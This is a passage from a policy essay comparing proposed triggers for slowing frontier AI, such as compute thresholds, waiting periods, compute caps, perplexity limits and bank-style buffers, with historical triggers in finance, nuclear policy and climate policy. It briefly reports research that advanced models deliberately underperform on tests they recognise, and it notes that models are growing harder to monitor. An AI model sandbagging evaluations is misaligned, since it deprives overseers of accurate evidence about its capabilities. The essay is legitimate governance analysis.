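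Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), favor regulating the largest developers as companies over regulating individual models. A law could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. More efficient training would not exempt such a company, and its duties could cover security and internal use as well as its products. Spending is also a better test than revenue for a well-funded start-up that has nothing on the market yet. But size is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and a company could keep its spending just below the threshold, as American banks do with their assets. Size is therefore a reasonably good basis for deciding which companies to inspect, but it is less useful for deciding when an activity must stop.

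### Who can move the threshold

The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It must do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it has no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. A review clause in the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years thereafter. AI developers may release several generations of models between reports.

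California's reviews start much sooner. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The review is therefore one of Kamin's alarm bells, and GAO's experience of advising Congress on bank triggers for three decades suggests that the department's recommendations may have little effect.

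### A waiting period for new models

In June 2026, Amodei called for the American government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside tests, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. The government could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

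The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the abilities of later models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

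This trigger is attractive because completing a new model starts the 60-day period, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. But the default favours the developer. After 60 days the company may go ahead unless the agency acts, which is the reverse of the Iran snapback. An understaffed or intimidated agency would therefore let every model through.

A wait also delays progress by less than the length of the wait, at least the first time, because the company keeps working with its older model. Suppose the new model would let researchers work 1.5 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, they do what would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose 25 days. If the new model would let them work three times as fast, they lose 50 days. The delay is therefore small when AI contributes little to research and grows as AI contributes more. The wait applies again to each new generation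 of models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), using medians from the group's own model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

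The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The second assumes that Anthropic's experiment continues the whole time that AI is rapidly automating AI research. The distributions around the medians are wide, and the model behind them assumes that advances in AI greatly speed up further AI research. If that effect is weaker, the delays would be smaller, but the rule would also be less burdensome. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

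The proposal's weakest point is his assumption about incremental improvements. A company could release a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last, much as Schelling's child wades in a little at a time. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A statute would have to specify how to determine whether each of those releases started its own wait.

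The exemption for safety work is another loophole. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, argues that most research mixes safety with capabilities and that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. Under its longer and simpler waiting period, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. It would ideally allow exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies gamed them.

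### Blocking models or capping research computing

Under Amodei's fifth principle, the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a capability threshold if its safeguards had not kept up. That would turn the if-then commitments of 2023 into law, and an outside authority would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. It would face the same difficulty as METR did at Anthropic, where METR could not determine from the available evidence whether AI had doubled the pace of research.

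Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would therefore have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. The publication requirement avoids the need to judge what counts as safety research, since a company that used those 25,000 chips for capabilities research would be giving the results to its competitors. Auditors inside the company would check the percentages. The company also could not buy AI-generated training data or train on its customers' data, because either would let it get around the cap on research.

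This kind of rule is much easier to check than a safety case, the developer's argument that a model is safe enough. It also treats all companies alike, so a government would find it harder to use against one it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time at lower levels of capability. The group thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. A cap also does not reward a company for building a safer but less efficient model.

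The group originally described an enforced limit on risk as its best guess at the ideal system, if regulators could run it well. In its illustration, assessors hold each company to about a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover, which compounds to roughly 42 percent for three companies over 18 months. That figure reflects how dangerous the group thinks the technology is more than anything a regulator could measure. By December Lifland was pointing readers to a newer post that argues against pacing based on safety cases for now. For a law that has to work soon, the cap seems better, mainly because auditors can count chips but cannot yet measure the probability of a takeover.

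A proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lies between the two. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend defining in advance the threshold at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources toward making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They are not certain that slowing AI is worth the downsides, so most of their recommendations concern preparation.

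### OpenAI's perplexity thresholds

OpenAI proposed shared standards at about the same time. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. With N tokens,

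log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is 0.84 and its perplexity 2.3. It was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for its models on OpenAI's own internal computer code.

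| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind nobody can specify yet |

(The perplexities assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.) Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One candidate milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing this limit to focus on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki gave no number or date for the limit (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score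 to Set AI Safety Limits*).

Perplexity is a better indicator than compute because it reflects improved methods as well as more compute. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

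The worst weakness of a perplexity threshold is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years developers taught models to reason at length before answering, and the models became far more capable. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Pachocki concedes this, and OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but the trigger would then depend heavily on those evaluations.

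Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one company splits text into tokens averaging four characters and scores 0.8, while another uses tokens averaging five characters and scores 1.0. Both score 0.2 per character, so their models predict equally well, but a limit of 0.9 would stop only the first. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and splitting the text the same way. It reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said companies might need to report scores per byte instead. They would also need test data that no developer had trained on. That is difficult when the data is one company's private code, and it becomes more difficult when a good score can delay a product.

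Pachocki himself points out that no model can predict text perfectly and that nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that floor, smaller and smaller improvements in the score would correspond to larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow a larger jump at each step.

### Too little or too much power to stop

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. He thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, so a 90-day wait would not be enough.

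Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little, and that a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to forget to start again. Her argument depends on her estimate of the danger, because for anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low, years without better medicines are a serious loss.

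Other critics worry about the official with the power to block. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, Freedom Bunker reported. He also expects the rules to shield companies with armies of lawyers from competitors that can't afford to comply. David Sacks, a technology investor, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Le Pogam overstates when he claims that Amodei spends no time on restraining officials, since the outline calls for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But officials following that process would still have to use their judgement, and Lifland thinks disputed calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power anyway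 because he trusts the companies less.

The distrust is a good reason to prefer rules that leave officials little to decide. A fixed wait or a cap on research computing gives them few chances to favour anyone, though the power to extend the wait would add some.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy, so a three-month delay would shrink the American lead by less than three months. On these figures, a 60-to-90-day wait looks short enough to keep the United States ahead, but it is less clear whether people in Washington will see it that way. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI,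 asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If fear of China can justify lifting the limits and nobody has said how large a lead is enough, opponents can always argue for a waiver.

### A treaty with a ceiling on training

An international agreement would remove much of that argument. One of the deals Lifland names as a goal comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems.

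The proposed agreement's compute ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and crossing it would be illegal, whereas crossing the other two only triggers a set of duties. Governments would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. Because better methods would let developers do more and more below any fixed ceiling, the agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. This ban addresses the main objection to compute thresholds, but enforcing it would require policing what scientists study, which is far harder than counting chips.

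The proposal concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The two leading countries would have to give up work on larger models before anyone has shown that the next one is dangerous. Governments accepted early limits on CFCs when substitutes were nearly available, but a country that expects superintelligence to bring military or economic dominance has no substitute for it.

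## What separated working triggers from failed ones, and what carries over to AI

A trigger can succeed in two ways. The promised response can happen on time, and it can do some good. Many of the cases below succeeded in only one way.

| Case | Indicator | Who judges it | If nobody acts | Who can stop the response | Did it fire, and what followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | A government's belief that Iran is in serious breach | Any participant in the deal | After a notice, sanctions return | Security Council, subject to veto | Failed in 2020; in 2025 sanctions returned, with weak enforcement |
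| Pressler amendment | Whether Pakistan has a nuclear device | US president | Aid stops | President, by signing a certificate | Aid stopped in 1990, too late |
| Glenn amendment | A nuclear explosion | US president | After a finding, sanctions begin | Congress, by a new law | Sanctions in 1998, all waived by 2001 |
| Davis-Besse reactor | Leakage | Owner and NRC | After a finding, shutdown | NRC | Did not fire; workers found the damage by chance |
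| Bank capital rules | Capital ratios | Regulators, from the bank's accounts | Restrictions, then closure | Two regulators jointly | Fired for hundreds of banks after 2006; losses hardly fell |
| American trading halts | Fall in share prices | Computer | Trading stops | Nobody did | Four orderly pauses in March 2020 |
| Chinese trading halts | Fall in share prices | Automatic | Trading stops | Securities regulator | Fired on two of four days, then suspended |
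| Money fund gates | Easily sold assets | Fund | No gate | Fund's managers | No gates; investors fled funds near the threshold |
| Swiss fuel levy | Past emissions | Government, from statistics | Levy rises | Government, by ordinance | Rose to its legal maximum; emissions still above target |
| EU permit reserve | Permits in circulation | European Commission, by formula | Fewer permits at auction | EU lawmakers | Fired on schedule; surplus fell |
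| German climate law | Emissions by sector | Expert panel | No new measures | Cabinet, then parliament | Fired repeatedly; parliament loosened the law |
| Montreal Protocol reviews | Scientific and technical assessments | Parties | Limits stay the same | Just over a third of parties voting | Full phase-out of CFCs |
| NPT reviews | Date | Parties | Treaty continues | Any party can block a joint text | Six of 11 conferences ended without agreement |
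| Paris reviews | Joint progress | Parties | Old pledges remain | Each government, for its own pledge | Most 2035 pledges were late |
| AI developers' thresholds | Tests and judgement | Developer | Usually nothing | Developer | More safeguards; Anthropic dropped its pause pledge |
| EU AI Act | Training computation | Provider and Commission | Extra duties apply | Commission, if the provider rebuts the presumption | Duties in force since August 2025; too early to judge |

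Sixteen cases are too few for statistics, and many of their features occur together. But one clear exception can show that a feature is not enough to make a trigger work by itself, or that a trigger can work without it.

### Five explanations and their exceptions

Early, visible indicators explain only some of the difference between working and failed triggers. Bank capital was a late indicator, since it fell only after loans had gone bad. But money market funds published their liquid assets every day, well before any fund ran out of cash, and investors used the figure to help decide which funds to flee. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners saw its weaknesses more than a year before it failed, but their warnings led to no effective action. The Swiss levy rose on schedule even though it relied on emissions from two years earlier. That delay was tolerable because each extra tonne of CO2 adds only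 a little damage. Early warning matters much more when the harm is sudden or permanent.

Of the five explanations, the one with the best record is a default response, meaning one that happens unless somebody stops it. The Swiss levy, the EU reserve and the American trading halts all had one, while Germany's emergency programmes needed new decisions that ministers avoided. But the Pressler amendment had a strong default too, and two presidents stopped it with a signature each year until 1990. The Iran snapback was much harder to stop, but its default could only restore the sanctions on paper, because other governments had to enforce them. The Chinese trading halt was fully automatic, but the rule lasted only four days. The Montreal Protocol succeeded through new decisions instead, as its parties repeatedly voted to tighten its limits. A default seems to work best when it is hard to stop and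 when whoever runs the trigger can also carry out the response.

It should also help if the person deciding does not stand to lose from the response. American presidents and German transport ministers did stand to lose, and both avoided acting. Independence did not guarantee action, since the NRC allowed a delay at Davis-Besse even though it would not have paid for an early shutdown. Others acted despite what they stood to lose. The Swiss government raised an unpopular levy weeks after voters had rejected a higher ceiling, but its rule left little to decide. AI developers added safeguards at their own expense, but these cost little compared with a halt. Independence therefore matters most when the response is expensive and the facts are open to argument.

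People are more willing to use a modest response, such as a 15-minute pause or a few extra francs per tonne. France, Germany and Britain waited six years to use a snapback that had no milder version. However, President Clinton imposed the severe Glenn sanctions within days, and Congress soon began to weaken them. Modest responses can also achieve too little. Graded restrictions on failing American banks reduced losses so slightly that the difference may have been due to chance.

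Anticipation can undermine a trigger or help it work, so the remaining explanation, that triggers work when people have little scope to anticipate them, is wrong as a general rule. With the Chinese trading halts and the money market funds, people brought the threshold closer by protecting themselves. But fear of the thresholds probably helped to raise American banks' capital in the 1990s, and the prospect of tighter limits encouraged investment in substitutes for CFCs.

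### How early an AI trigger would have to fire

The lead-time rule sets the threshold by halving the dangerous level once for each doubling that would occur during the response time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete reliably is doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously. The estimate rests on METR's tests, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

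Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a month of expert work, about 160 hours, and that the safeguard takes a year. Three doublings fit into that year, so work must begin at

160 ÷ 2³ = 20 hours.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If the trend held, models passed 20 hours around the middle of that year and would reach 160 hours around the middle of 2027. METR could say only that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of its tests. A company following this rule would therefore have to act at a level the best-known test could barely measure.

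The four-month figure is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests of hacking skills. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

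The table shows the threshold, in hours of expert work, for each estimate and for safeguards that take different times to build.

| Doubling time | 6-month safeguard | 12-month safeguard | 18-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| 4.7 months | 66 | 27 | 11 |
| 5.7 months | 77 | 37 | 18 |
| 8 months | 95 | 57 | 34 |

A regulator who relied on AISI's November estimate would have set the threshold at 57 hours for a safeguard that takes a year to prepare. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, models would have reached about twice the dangerous level by the time the safeguard was ready.

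AISI's tests also have weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI limits how much text a model may process, so the results understate what the model can do. Leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on one unusual model. But doubling the task length does not necessarily double the danger, and the results do not show how well models would do against defended systems.

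The one year allowed for putting a safeguard in place is an assumption. A company can add a filter much faster, while protecting a model from a determined foreign government could take longer. Companies can shorten the response time by preparing safeguards in advance. With a four-month doubling time, if a safeguard took only three months to switch on, the threshold could be about 95 hours instead of 20, which would leave more time to gather evidence.

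### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank regulators argue about capital ratios but agree on what the ratios measure, while AI has no agreed unit of danger. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), there is more disagreement about what an AI test should measure than about an airworthiness standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's thresholds only 25 percent for how well they were defined in numbers. The paper found one threshold for AI research quite precise, but Anthropic had not said how it would measure it.

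Disputes like the one over Anthropic's research threshold are hard to settle without an agreed unit. An agreed unit would not be enough, though, since Silicon Valley Bank had an excellent capital ratio before it failed.

AI models may also behave differently when tested, whereas a reactor leak is the same size whether or not an inspector is present. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites research showing that advanced models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise. This weakens the most useful feature of early AI tests, that a low score gave some assurance of safety. Regulators would need other evidence too, such as training computation, records of how a company uses a model internally, and incidents.

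A market-wide trading halt stops everyone at once, but if one AI company pauses, its rivals may overtake it. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and asked for common standards so that slower companies would not be at a disadvantage. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who rules on disputes, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Governments took decades to learn how to verify some arms treaties.

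The last difference is that some mistakes in AI cannot be reversed. Regulators can reopen a market or shut down a reactor they wrongly allowed to run, but nobody can recall a model once thieves or the public have copies of its weights. Mehta notes that finance has central banks to supply emergency money when other protections fail, whereas AI has no comparable rescue. A waiver that would be a tolerable risk in climate policy could therefore have permanent effects in AI.

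*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require AI incidents to be reported only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the best chance to limit the damage may have passed.

### Could an announced pause cause a rush?

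Suppose a law stops all new training runs once any company's model reaches a certain score, but lets companies finish runs already under way. Each company would want to start its next large run before anyone reached the score. A company that was ahead when the pause began would also keep its lead until the pause ended. Mehta warns that companies facing stricter rules at a milestone may race to cross it sooner or hide their progress. Hiding progress would damage the trigger more, because regulators could no longer tell how close models were to the score.

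Companies have limited room to speed up because the leading developers are already competing hard and their supply of chips restricts how much they can train. They might find it easier to save time by cutting safety tests, which would make the rush dangerous even if they reached the threshold only a few weeks sooner.

Whether companies rush to get ahead of a rule depends partly on its details. An exemption for training runs already under way encourages companies to start runs sooner. A waiting period that begins when a company finishes each new model gives less reason to hurry, because finishing early doesn't avoid the wait. Companies might still hurry to finish models before such a law took effect. A short pause that applies to everyone, like the 15-minute trading halts, would also reduce what a company could gain from being ahead.

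### Bank-style safety buffers

Mehta's paper is the most developed attempt to adapt one of these regimes to AI. It borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and applies the idea to models that AI companies use internally. These are often a company's most capable models, and regulators see the least of them. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses. Three scores would determine how tightly the company had to restrict each model.

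The main score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

training computation × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta's invented model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying these gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so assessors use the top of their estimated ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The example's threshold for the strictest tier is 5 × 10²⁵, so withholding information puts the model in that tier, whereas missing evidence at Davis-Besse benefited the owner.

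The second score counts the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have full access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

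The model falls short of the required 1,000 weighted hours. It also scores 0.62 out of 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model, stop it from changing production software, withhold it from new users and arrange independent tests. All these numbers are illustrative, and Mehta wants a pilot to set the real ones.

The design has several features that worked elsewhere. The scores determine a graded response, and requirements tighten when the whole industry speeds up. The requirements normally depend on measurements over recent weeks or months, which reduces the incentive to rush past a single threshold, but an alarming test result can tighten them at once. Mehta also expects companies to manipulate their scores, much as banks have lowered their risk estimates by choosing favourable assumptions. Bank regulators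 responded by requiring that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets not fall below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI.

The word "buffer" overstates the protection, however, because hours of testing cannot absorb the harm from an escaped model the way a bank's capital absorbs its losses. The company in the example could also reach 1,000 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, without adding any outside testers. And because the autonomy score is relative to the industry's most autonomous system, it would stay the same if every model became twice as autonomous. The main score would not detect this change, though Mehta's separate index of industry-wide surges might, because it includes test results.

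Mehta lists three other limits of the comparison: AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that auditors can check, no market continuously prices an AI company's risk, and AI changes within weeks or months rather than over a multi-year credit cycle. Mehta concedes that the proposed ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance, and says pilot exercises should test them. The proposal also lacks a strong default at the start, because the pilot would be voluntary and the two American agencies that would run it cannot compel AI companies to report.

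### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also note that private companies lead AI development, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Many of these objections target proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, and the IAEA itself has had problems with enforcement.

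Some researchers propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nuclear history also has no close parallel to a trained model that anyone can download.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even if the cases are not closely similar, because it supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and warns against past mistakes. The first two reasons are convincing, but a warning applies only if the cause of the earlier failure is also present in AI. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to an AI treaty for the same reason.

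Nuclear sanctions seem to have deterred governments that depended on the United States, but that success is less certain to carry over to AI. A threat to withhold chips might deter a developer that needs more of them, but would do little to deter one that already has enough.

### Which lessons still apply

The default matters more when tests are unreliable, because whoever has to prove something will often fail. When the evidence is uncertain, a model will go ahead if regulators must prove it is dangerous, but will be held back if the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is safer, but it will delay some harmless models, so the early responses need to impose little burden.

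Training computation is a reasonable trigger for such early steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as a way to find potentially high-risk models and start further scrutiny, and a false alarm at that stage leads only to some extra testing. Restricting who may use a dangerous ability is another intermediate step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that current threshold rules set out what developers must do but do little to specify who may have access.

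The case for independent judgement also carries over to AI, and is probably stronger there because the evidence is so open to interpretation. Davis-Besse shows that an independent regulator can still give way, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons before granting a waiver. An outside assessor would be a weak substitute if it had no access to the company's evidence or no power over the response.

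Some AI triggers should fire before anyone can prove harm. Gomez and colleagues take as their model the World Health Organization's rules, which require a report of even a single case of smallpox. They would treat the theft of model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control the same way. Even a wider set of triggers can miss incidents. When they tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents, the criteria did not flag an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

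Other harms build up gradually, with no single moment to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fired whenever such harm existed would fire constantly. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud. The same approach would have suited the leak at Davis-Besse.

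Costly pauses by a single company are the hardest to carry over to AI, because rivals can gain from them and the company can end them when it likes. A joint pause needs institutions that can verify it, and Chatham House found that crises seldom create such institutions from nothing. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave new powers to existing central banks and finance ministries. The rules that followed included scores that automatically subject globally important banks to closer supervision and higher capital requirements. COVID-19 was an even wider emergency, but it produced few lasting international institutions, partly because the World Health Organization was already weak and governments disagreed about whom to blame.
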